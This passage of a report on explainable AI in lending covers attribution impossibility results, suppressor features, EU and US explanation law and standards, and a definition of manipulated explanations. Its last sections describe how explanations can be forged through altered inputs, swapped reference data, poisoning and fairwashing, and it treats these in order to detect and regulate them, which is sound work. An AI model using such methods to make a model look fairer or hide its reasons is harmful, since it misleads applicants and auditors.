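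The same tests show that stability and usefulness are different properties. An explanation that never changed had a perfect reliability of 1, but the features it picked out were worthless for prediction. A gradient-based method had a reliability over time of only 0.21, yet a simple model built on its top features explained 87% of the variation in the target. Sengupta and colleagues call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, though the gradient result suggests that it isn't always necessary.

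All these figures are averages over ordinary variation. DFKI separately lists tests of deliberate attacks, which measure how much an attacker can alter an explanation with a limited change to the input.

Sensitivity rules out explanations that are stable because they do not depend on the model. The usual check is the model parameter randomisation test, which replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers. A heat map that looks the same afterwards cannot reflect what the network learned. Here too, someone has to decide which changes should affect the explanation. For example, the toy lender's SHAP shares stay the same when its approval bar rises. This is a failure if the shares are meant to explain the decision, but not if they are meant to explain the score.

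### Understanding an explanation and acting on it

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, define comprehensibility as the ability to present information in a form that people can understand. They tie every explanation to a target group, a context and a goal, so an explanation of a smart coffee machine that suits a maintenance worker may be useless to the machine's owner. A simple test is to give recipients a new case and ask what the explanation implies about it. If they correctly say what it implies but the model does something else, the explanation is comprehensible but unfaithful. Asking people whether they are satisfied with an explanation tests neither comprehensibility nor faithfulness. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) lists satisfaction and an accurate mental model as separate indicators.

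Advice based on an explanation can fail in three ways, which correspond to assumptions that Haufe and colleagues identify. The recipient may be unable to make the change, the change may not affect the model's output, or it may affect the output but not the real outcome that the model predicts. For example, an applicant who moves a debt into a partner's name might get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it, which may satisfy the applicant but not the lender.

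Attributions are especially risky as advice. A share of −10 for income looks like a reason to earn more, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such inferences can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, and both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have them:

- *Completeness*, in the sense of adding up: the shares sum to f(x) minus the average of f over the reference data.
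- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 12, and the reference applicants, who all earn much more, score 32 on average. Completeness fixes income's share at 12 − 32 = −20, whether the score rises, falls or stays flat as income moves slightly above £30,000. An applicant who takes the −20 as advice to earn a little more may therefore end up with a lower score.

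The general proof makes three assumptions. The feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around the applicant's own. Some reference data must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The user then tries to tell two hypotheses apart, for example that a higher income raises the score or that it lowers it. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

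true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1

where each rate is the worst over all models that fit the hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

This is a worst case, so attributions might still do better on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output depended much on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on both tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method was much better than chance on images.

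The mistake can affect serious decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results. The theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general.

SHAP's arithmetic is still correct, but SHAP compares a person with a reference group, while someone who wants advice needs to know what a particular change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question and then running the model many times on altered inputs. The gradient also gives the right answer for an infinitesimally small change, and most attribution methods work for linear models such as the toy lender's. An applicant without access to the model can't run it and has to rely on the lender to ask the right question.

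### What counts as a correct attribution?

Haufe and colleagues describe an even more basic problem, which a parcel service can illustrate. The service wants to predict the weight z of a parcel's contents. It knows the total weight, x₁ = z + d, and the weight of the packaging, x₂ = d. Heavy packaging is no more common with heavy contents than with light ones. The best possible model is x₁ − x₂, which always gives exactly z. (Apart from the parcels, this is their example with one sign reversed.)

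The model must use x₂, although x₂ alone contains no information about z. Such a feature is called a *suppressor* because it helps the model remove an unwanted part of another feature. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need age to interpret the reading.

Suppose that contents average 5 kg and packaging 2 kg. A parcel with 5 kg of contents and 6 kg of packaging has x₁ = 11 and x₂ = 6, and the model correctly predicts 5 kg, which is the average. The marginal version of SHAP gives x₁ a share of 11 − 7 = 4 and x₂ a share of −(6 − 2) = −4, so the explanation contains two large shares even though the prediction is average. The conditional version gives smaller but nonzero shares, which are 1 and −1 if the contents and packaging weights follow bell curves with the same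 spread. LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals also give importance to suppressors.

Whether they should depends on the question:

| Question about the packaging weight x₂ | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formula use it? | Yes, with a weight of −1 |
| Would predictions be worse without it? | Yes |
| Does it tell us anything about the contents on its own? | No |
| Does the model's output vary with it from parcel to parcel? | No, the output is always z |
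| Would heavier packaging change the output? | No, because x₁ would rise by the same amount |

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) distinguishes four things an explanation can be about: the fitted model, the data it learned from, the wider population and real-world causes. For example, an attribution of zero to x₂ would be wrong about the model's formula but right about the association between packaging and contents in the population.

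This is why Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the problem before they design a method. They complain that LIME's creators never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm became the definition of importance. The usual tests don't help, because removing x₂ makes the predictions worse, so a removal test gives higher scores to methods that call it important. A common axiom, confusingly also called sensitivity, requires a feature to get a non-zero share if changing only that feature from its baseline changes the prediction. This axiom addresses the question about the formula but gives no reason to prefer that question to the others.

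Haufe and colleagues count it as a failure when an explanation assigns importance to a suppressor. This seems right for a scientist looking for new risk factors, but too strong for someone who wants to know how the model calculates its result. In an audit for discrimination, a high share for gender does not prove that the model uses gender as a sign of ability or risk, because it may be using gender to correct another input. But the output still depends on gender when everything else in the application stays the same. Whether this is acceptable is a legal and moral question that cannot be settled from the share.

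A readable model has the same problem. Someone who reads x₁ − x₂ without knowing how the data arose could easily conclude that heavy packaging is a sign of light contents.

### When the requirements conflict

Even when the question is clear, an explanation may be unable to meet every requirement. Suppose a badly trained lending model adds 10 points to the score as income rises from £30,000 to £31,000, takes them off again between £31,000 and £32,000, and continues in this way. Slightly more income would raise the score of an applicant on £30,900 but lower the score of one on £31,100. Faithful explanations for these two people would be opposites despite their similar incomes, so they would do badly in a stability test. A smoothed explanation that income makes no difference would be stable but false for both.

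The unstable explanations are better here, because the instability comes from the model and an auditor would want to know about it. If the instability instead comes from the random sampling in SHAP or LIME, the provider can reduce it by taking more samples, without making the explanation less faithful.

Retraining creates a similar conflict. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by importance and define three properties:

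- *Faithful*: the ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is larger.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order.

Suppose a lender's data contain annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. One random seed may produce a model that relies more on income, and another seed a model that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. To be stable, it must also put income first for the second model, but to be faithful to that model, it must put the ratio first. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. This assumes only that training can produce both kinds of model, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found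 unstable attributions in 68%.

Their solution is to train at least 25 models, average the attributions and report a tie when two features are equally important on average. This gives up a complete ranking in return for stability. But one particular model refused the applicant, and a faithful explanation of that model need not hold for others the lender could have trained. Averaging is better suited to finding out what such models generally rely on. The instability should still worry the lender, since retraining on the same data could change the main reason it gives for the same refusal.

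### Which falsehoods are acceptable?

An explanation that replaces a complex model with a simpler one must differ from it somewhere, as Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations points out. In July 2026, Li published a theorem about what can happen to such a simplification when the population changes. It compares f_E, the simple model that the explanation implies, with the true model f_W. Each prediction has a loss, or penalty for error, between 0 and B. The theorem assumes that

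- on the original population, the average losses of the two models differ by at most ε₀
- there is a group A for which the average loss of f_E is higher than that of f_W by at least δ.

Now mix the populations, so that a fraction λ comes from group A and the rest from the original population. The average loss of f_E then exceeds that of f_W by at least

λδ − ε₀

while the loss of f_W itself changes by at most λB. For example, a simplified explanation of a credit model might be within 2 percentage points of the true error rate overall, but 50 points worse for self-employed people. If self-employed people make up the added 20% of a new population, its error rate will be at least 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8 points too high.

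Li concludes that no single explanation that simplifies the model can stay faithful under every distribution. The theorem assumes that group A exists instead of proving it, but any simplification that is wrong for some people in the actual population will have at least a small group of this kind. The explanation may still be faithful for the applicants a lender is likely to see. The theorem also doesn't apply to a counterfactual about one applicant, because it isn't meant to approximate the model for anyone else.

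Li uses "faithfulness" to mean closeness to the true relationships in the data rather than to the model. In a simulation, Li trained five kinds of model on 10,000 credit scores generated by a known formula. Under that formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than missed payments, but SHAP reversed the order for two of the five models. Those attributions could still have described the two models perfectly. If f_W is instead the lender's own model and the loss measures disagreement with its outputs, the same inequality applies to faithfulness in the ordinary sense.

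If simplified explanations are always false somewhere, we need to know which falsehoods matter. Sullivan approaches this question through *idealisation*, the deliberate distortion scientists use to simplify a theory. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they did not interact. This is false, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions make almost no difference to the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. Other distortions are harmful. A 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. As a result, a disproportionate share of the blame fell on farms.

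The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that methods such as LIME can be useful idealisations. As Sullivan summarises his view, they simplify the model, point out what made a difference and concentrate on one causal pattern. If so, a method can help people understand a model even if it calculates differently and does not match the model everywhere. Sullivan agrees that being false does not by itself count against a method, but adds that the method must succeed at idealising, not just aim to.

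Her SIDEs framework (the name stands for separating idealisation from deceptive explanations) begins with the purpose of the explanation. Researchers then choose a kind of idealisation that suits this purpose, the values that should govern it and a rule for testing it, and check that recipients understand its limits. If the aim is to distort only what makes no difference, she suggests three possible rules:

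- *Map*: the explanation gives the same output as the model for every input.
- *Elimination*: removing the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged.
- *Prob*: one of these rules holds with at least a chosen probability.

LIME and SHAP fail the first test. The second is more promising for individual decisions because it checks whether the omitted features were irrelevant. Suppose the toy lender tells the refused applicant that only income and debt mattered. An auditor removes job tenure by replacing the applicant's two years with the reference average of four. The score rises from 12 to 18, the application is still refused, and the explanation passes the test. But with the alternative reference group from earlier, which averaged five years, the score rises to 21 and the decision changes. The same explanation now fails, so a standard that used this test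 would also have to specify the reference data.

Sullivan also considers using several methods together, since each distorts the model in a different way. This could help engineers audit a model, but it would require a rule for combining conflicting results, and applicants might find several explanations more confusing than one.

The purpose of an explanation matters most for counterfactuals. A counterfactual that explains how the model works can ignore real-world links between income, debt and job tenure if the model ignores them too. One offered as advice must account for them, because changing jobs to earn more would reset the applicant's years in the job to zero. In the toy model, a new job that pays £38,000 gives a score of 38 − 24 + 0 = 14, so an applicant who acted on the explanation would be refused again, even though it was true of the model.

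Sullivan even allows advice to leave out the main reason for a decision, as long as the recipient can tell that it is only advice. This seems too permissive when the recipient may also need to contest the decision. In the earlier case of the lender that adds points for men, a woman could follow the advice to earn more, get the loan, and never have a reason to suspect discrimination.

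## What laws and published standards now ask for

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and people in the European Union can demand an explanation of a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. These duties are binding, so a court can find that a lender has broken them. Technical documents on explainable AI cover methods in more detail, but most are non-binding guidance. Even when a rule is binding, a breach is hard to show if the rule includes no test for compliance. For example, a duty to provide "meaningful information" requires some explanation but doesn't specify how closely it must match the model.

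### The GDPR and the €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

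Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding on its own. Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union settled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. It had already disclosed that it gave certain socio-demographic data about CK equal weight in her score. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found this explanation insufficient. The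 company sent nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had done enough. CK then went to court again.

The information CK had received also appeared to be false. It showed her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to a refusal over €10 a month. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least her own data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

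The Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of a different calculation would not comply. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it reached its real assessment and why that differed from the favourable one it had shown CK.

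The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Simplifying an explanation can make it less faithful to the model, and the ruling sets no limit on how far the two may differ, so national courts will have to decide case by case.

The Court did suggest that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual. But the toy lender's refused applicant had three counterfactuals, and the ruling doesn't settle whether the lender must give all three or may choose one.

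### Who can check the explanation?

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be complete enough for the recipient to check its accuracy. The Court of Justice answered this together with other questions, and its answer contains no such requirement. It noted that people have a separate right to check their own personal data. CK can therefore check whether the company has her correct date of birth, but she has no guaranteed way to check whether the explanation describes the real calculation.

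The GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need from a controller, so an authority could act as the auditor and compare the explanation with the model. The ruling does not oblige it to do so.

The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. That can be all of it, but protecting secrets can't justify refusing all information.

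This means the provider of the explanation no longer decides what stays secret. The procedure is meant to settle what to disclose, but a judge who sees the formula might also notice that the explanation is false. The same procedure would probably apply if an applicant asked for the reference data behind a SHAP explanation, since those rows are usually records of other people.

Although Dun & Bradstreet did not itself refuse CK a contract, the Court had held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. But if an employee seriously considers the score alongside other evidence, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation under these GDPR articles.

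### The AI Act's right to explanation

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, fills part of this gap. It distinguishes the company that develops an AI system from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. (The Act calls the developer the "provider", but here a provider is whoever produces the explanation, which will often be the deployer.)

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's official text as amended in 2026, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of an AI system. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the final decision.

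The deployer must explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This could be much less than an explanation of the model. The toy lender might write: "Our system calculated a score from your income, debts and job history. A member of staff refused your application because the score was too low." This describes the role of the system and arguably the main elements of the decision, but the applicant still doesn't know what lowered the score.

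The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), an umbrella group for national consumer bodies, wants a stricter reading of Article 86. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also applies to Article 86, because both rights exist so that people can use their other rights. An explanation would then have to give people enough information to recognise discrimination or a breach of the Act and complain about it. BEUC also wants deployers to send explanations without being asked, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse to explain a decision.

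The argument about purpose is convincing, but the Court relied on the words "logic involved", which Article 86 does not contain. BEUC asked for official guidelines to settle such points, but the 2026 amendments to the Act did not require the Commission to issue any on Article 86. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant refused by a fully automated decision would use the GDPR.

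### When do the AI Act's rules apply?

The EU changed some of the AI Act's dates just before the main part of the Act took effect. According to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 15, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

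Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its date of application as 2 August 2026. On paper, lenders have owed explanations since August, but until the end of 2027 developers don't have to give them the information they may need.

In practice, lenders may not have any duties under Article 86 yet. The AI Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, also changes Article 111, which covers older systems. If a high-risk system came onto the market before the new dates, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from those dates on. Every credit-scoring system now in use counts as an older system. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk also don't apply until December 2027.

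On a literal reading, no applicant can enforce Article 86 against a private lender before December 2027, and even then only if the system is new or redesigned. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A court might read Article 86 as having some effect sooner, but an applicant who needs an explanation today would be safer relying on the GDPR.

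### Information for deployers, and protection against attacks

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, and to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, "where applicable", describe its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

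Because of those two words, a developer whose system has no explanation tool doesn't have to describe one, though the lender must still be able to interpret the score. If the system does have a tool, the instructions must describe it correctly but don't have to report how faithful or stable its explanations are. The accuracy figure measures the accuracy of the predictions. The developer must also provide information about the training data when appropriate, but Article 13 doesn't mention the reference data used for explanations.

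The European Commission's *Article 15* is the only one of these EU provisions that deals directly with manipulated data. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause errors.

Lawmakers evidently had wrong predictions in mind, and some attacks on explanations fit these categories better than others. Suppose an outsider adds false records to the toy lender's training data, which leaves most decisions unchanged but makes recourse harder. The poisoning clause probably covers this because it applies to any attempt to manipulate the training data, whatever the result. An altered input that changes the explanation but not the decision is harder to fit into these categories, since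 the model hasn't made a mistake.

An outsider who replaces the reference data doesn't change the model, so Article 15 would apply only if the explanation counts as one of the system's outputs. The Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and an explanation could be "content" if the developer built the explanation tool into the system. This is less clear if the lender uses separate software to produce the explanation.

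The word "unauthorised" creates a larger gap because it limits Article 15 to protecting the lender from attackers. A lender that chooses a reference group to make income disappear from its explanations is authorised to use its own system, so the article does not protect applicants against this. They would have to argue that the explanation was not meaningful.

The Act allows independent checks but does not require anyone to run one on the explanations. Developers of credit-scoring systems generally assess their own compliance. After the 2026 amendments, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation they need through the authority that supervises the system. The Commission's AI Office can order access to a system and appoint independent experts, but mainly for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for very large online platforms.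 A national authority would usually supervise a lender's scoring system.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American duty is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough, so the toy lender couldn't just write "you scored 12 and needed 20".

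The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. Like the EU ruling, this requires explanations to be faithful but sets no numerical threshold. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" is enough, and the lender doesn't have to say what change would have led to approval. The commentary also notes that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

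A lender that uses a scoring system has to pick the principal reasons from among all the factors. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both of which look for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. Any other method that gives substantially similar results to either is also acceptable.

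These two choices of reference data can produce opposite answers. Suppose the toy lender's original reference group represents all its applicants, so that the refused applicant's points below average on each factor are the earlier SHAP shares without their minus signs. Suppose also that applicants who only just passed have, on average, £32,000 of income, £10,000 of debt and three years in the job, for a score of 32 − 20 + 9 = 21. The refused applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has two years in the job.

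| Factor | Points below the average of all applicants | Points below the average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 2 |
| Time in job | 6 | 3 |
| Debt | 4 | 4 |

Income is the main reason and debt the least important when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but the order is reversed when the comparison is with those who just passed. The lender could list all three factors, but with 50 factors and room for four reasons, the comparison group could determine whether a factor appears in the notice. Regulation B is unusual in addressing the reference data, but it lets the lender choose the comparison group and doesn't require the lender to tell the applicant which one it used.

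The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued guidance on how the duty applies to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. It warned in a footnote that post-hoc methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), it addressed the sample forms that come with Regulation B and concluded that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the form if that reason is not the real one.

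The CFPB withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender with an opaque model must still give accurate and specific reasons. But the footnote was the closest a US regulator had come to requiring a faithfulness check for post-hoc explanations of credit decisions. An applicant who wants such a check must now argue that the regulation's general wording requires it.

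Regulation B has no rule on manipulated explanations. It requires lenders to keep application records, for 25 months in most consumer cases. An examiner could use these records to recalculate the reasons for a decision, but only if the lender had also kept the model version and the averages it used.

### Technical documents

Lawmakers often leave details to technical standards, which might be expected to supply the missing tests. So far they mostly haven't.

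The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Phillips and colleagues, who wrote it for NIST, propose that

- a system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (*explanation*)
- the people it is meant for can understand them (*meaningful*)
- they correctly reflect why the system produced the output (*explanation accuracy*)
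- the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output (*knowledge limits*).

NIST's principles for explainable AI distinguish the accuracy of an explanation, which is NIST's version of faithfulness, from the accuracy of the decision. NIST notes that measures of explanation accuracy are still under development, and it also discusses attacks that produce misleading explanations. The principles are voluntary and don't set a minimum score or a test that an explanation must pass.

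ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, describes methods of explanation and matches them to the objectives of different groups, such as developers, users and regulators. It is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or experts are not ready to agree on a full standard. Its stated scope is to describe approaches that people can use and to give guidance on when they apply. A lender could use it to choose between SHAP and a counterfactual, but a poor choice would not violate it.

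IEEE P2976, a project of the engineering association IEEE, is more ambitious. It is meant to set mandatory and optional requirements for calling a method or system explainable, with separate categories for partly and fully explainable systems. A system could fail such requirements, but the "P" means that this is a project, not an approved standard. The label "explainable" would also be of limited use to an applicant if it described the system in general, because an explainable system can still give a misleading explanation of a particular decision.

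The European standards for the AI Act could have the greatest legal effect. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing them at the Commission's request, on topics including transparency, robustness and cybersecurity. Using the standards will be voluntary, but once the EU has published the reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The EU postponed the requirements to 2027 and 2028 partly because the standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were supposed to have the standards before the requirements took effect.

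Once finished, these standards may specify what a developer has to tell a lender, but they are not designed to cover what the lender has to tell the applicant. They support the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as Articles 13 and 15, and Article 86 is outside that part of the Act.

The table compares the texts. Entries in rows marked "unverified" are provisional until someone checks them against the full document.

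| Text | Can someone fail it? | Method | Quality threshold | Reference data | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22, with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Yes | None required; a counterfactual may be enough | No number; must describe what the controller "actually applied" | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No number; instructions must be "correct" | No; training data "when appropriate" | Developer must report the system's tested robustness and cybersecurity |
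| AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No | "Appropriate" accuracy, for the system only | No | Yes, against unauthorised third parties |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On paper since August 2026 | No | No number; "clear and meaningful" | No | No |
| Regulation B and commentary (unverified) | Yes | Two examples, neither compulsory | No number; specific and accurate reasons | Two comparison groups; the lender chooses | No |
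| NIST's four principles (unverified) | No, guidance | Discusses several, requires none | No | No | Discusses attacks, sets no requirement |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (unverified) | No, guidance | Describes several, requires none | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| IEEE P2976 (unverified) | Not yet | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| European standards for the AI Act (unverified) | Not yet | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

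## When a changed explanation counts as a manipulated one

Forbidding manipulated explanations requires a way to tell them apart from explanations that changed for good reasons. If the toy lender retrains its model and starts to count debt more heavily, its explanations should change too. A new explanation for the same applicant is therefore not enough to show manipulation.

### A definition in four parts

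Someone manipulates an explanation E(f, x, D, s) if these four conditions hold:

- *Actor*: a person or organisation causes the change. This can be the provider, the recipient or an outsider.
- *Purpose*: the actor wants to influence what the explanation leads people to believe or do.
- *Altered input*: the actor changes the model f, the case x, the reference data D or the settings s. Changing the training data counts if it changes f.
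- *Something held fixed*: the actor preserves something that people would notice or check, such as the prediction, the model's accuracy or the appearance of the data.

Suppose a lender hopes to avoid complaints, so it swaps rows in its reference data, D, to make income drop out of the explanation. If the decision stays the same, this meets all four conditions.

Something has to stay fixed because otherwise the change would usually be either obvious or justified. In a survey of attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, point out that "why is this a cat?" and "why is this a dog?" are different questions, so a new prediction can call for a new explanation. For attacks on the input, *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* writes the idea as an optimisation problem. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ that maximises

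distance between E(x′) and E(x), subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε₁ and |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε₂

The two limits keep the prediction and the appearance of the data nearly fixed. For example, *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) changed the explanations of image classifications without changing the predicted class or visibly altering the images.

If the attacker alters the model instead, there are two common ways to define what stays fixed. Noppel and Wressnegger call the new model *ε-accurate* if its accuracy on test data is at most ε below the original's, and *ε-agreeing* if the two models' predictions differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Suppose two lending models each predict the outcomes of 900 out of 1,000 applicants correctly, but are wrong about different applicants. They are equally accurate, but their predictions differ for 200 applicants. A different explanation could be appropriate for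 those 200, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that an explanation should have stayed the same.

In an *explanation-preserving* attack, the attacker changes the prediction but keeps the old explanation, for example so that an analyst doesn't notice the change. An unchanged explanation can therefore count as manipulated if an honest explanation would have changed.

### Hard cases

Honest retraining is the easiest case to judge. Suppose a recession makes debt a stronger sign of default, and the lender's next model subtracts three times the debt instead of twice the debt. The refused applicant's score falls from 12 to 0, and debt's share goes from −4 to −6. This is not manipulation, because the lender changed f to improve its predictions, not to influence the explanations, and did not try to keep the old decisions.

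A careless choice of reference data is harder to classify. An analyst might take the first thousand rows of a file without noticing that it is sorted by income, and so end up with the low-income reference group from earlier. Applicants would get exactly the explanations the dishonest lender would have sent, and the same harm could follow. This isn't manipulation, because the analyst didn't intend to mislead anyone, but nobody can tell that from the explanation.

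If a colleague then points out the mistake and the lender keeps the rows because it likes the result, it has started to manipulate its explanations without changing any numbers. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, describes this kind of grey area, where people wilfully ignore or exploit known limitations of explanation methods. She warns that it makes strategic misuse hard to distinguish from a good-faith choice.

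Drift can change an explanation without anyone deciding to change it. If the lender's software refreshes the reference rows every month and their average income rises from £40,000 to £44,000, the applicant's share for income moves from −10 to −14. The model, the application and the decision haven't changed, so no one could tell from the numbers alone whether the cause was drift or an attack on D.

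Some developers train a model to produce particular explanations with good intentions. They penalize the model during training when its explanation departs from what an expert considers relevant, for example to make an image classifier rely on the object rather than the background. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that this resembles the way attackers train models. The model may stop relying on the background, or it may only learn to produce explanations that look right. In the second case, the explanations are as false as forged ones, even though nobody meant to mislead anyone.

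In the last hard case, the explanation is true. Suppose an outsider adds false records to the training data to make recourse harder, and the approval bar rises to 23, as in the earlier example, while most decisions stay the same. The refused applicant's new counterfactual, an income of £41,000, describes the poisoned model correctly and would pass a faithfulness test.

It makes sense to judge faithfulness by whether the explanation matches the model, and manipulation by how the explanation came about. If only false explanations counted as manipulated, this attacker would have manipulated only the model, but the explanation with the swapped reference group would not count as manipulated either, because all its shares are correct. The attacker's purpose still matters. If the outsider poisoned the data only to get their own loan approved, and other people's cost of recourse rose as a side effect,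 they attacked the model but not the explanations.

### Adversarial examples, fairwashing and ordinary disagreement

An ordinary *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. An attack on an explanation can use the same kind of alteration but leaves the prediction alone. Baniecki and Biecek write the two as

- attack on the prediction: x → x′, with f(x) ≠ f(x′)
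- attack on the explanation: x → x′, with f(x) ≈ f(x′) and E(x) ≠ E(x′).

They use the name "adversarial example" for both, which is confusing. They also note that adversarial examples are closely related to counterfactual explanations, which have a different aim. An honest applicant could use a search to find out that they need to earn £8,000 more, and a fraudster could use the same search to find out how much income to invent.

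Fairwashing is any attempt to make a model look fairer than it is. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Aïvodji and colleagues formalised it in 2019 as building a proxy model whose predictions are close to those of the unfair model but whose explanations look fair. The unfair model can keep making the decisions. Other methods alter the unfair model itself. Manipulation can also make a model look less fair than it is. In an example from Baniecki and Biecek, an attacker could make a patient's sex look more or less important to a model of heart attack risk.

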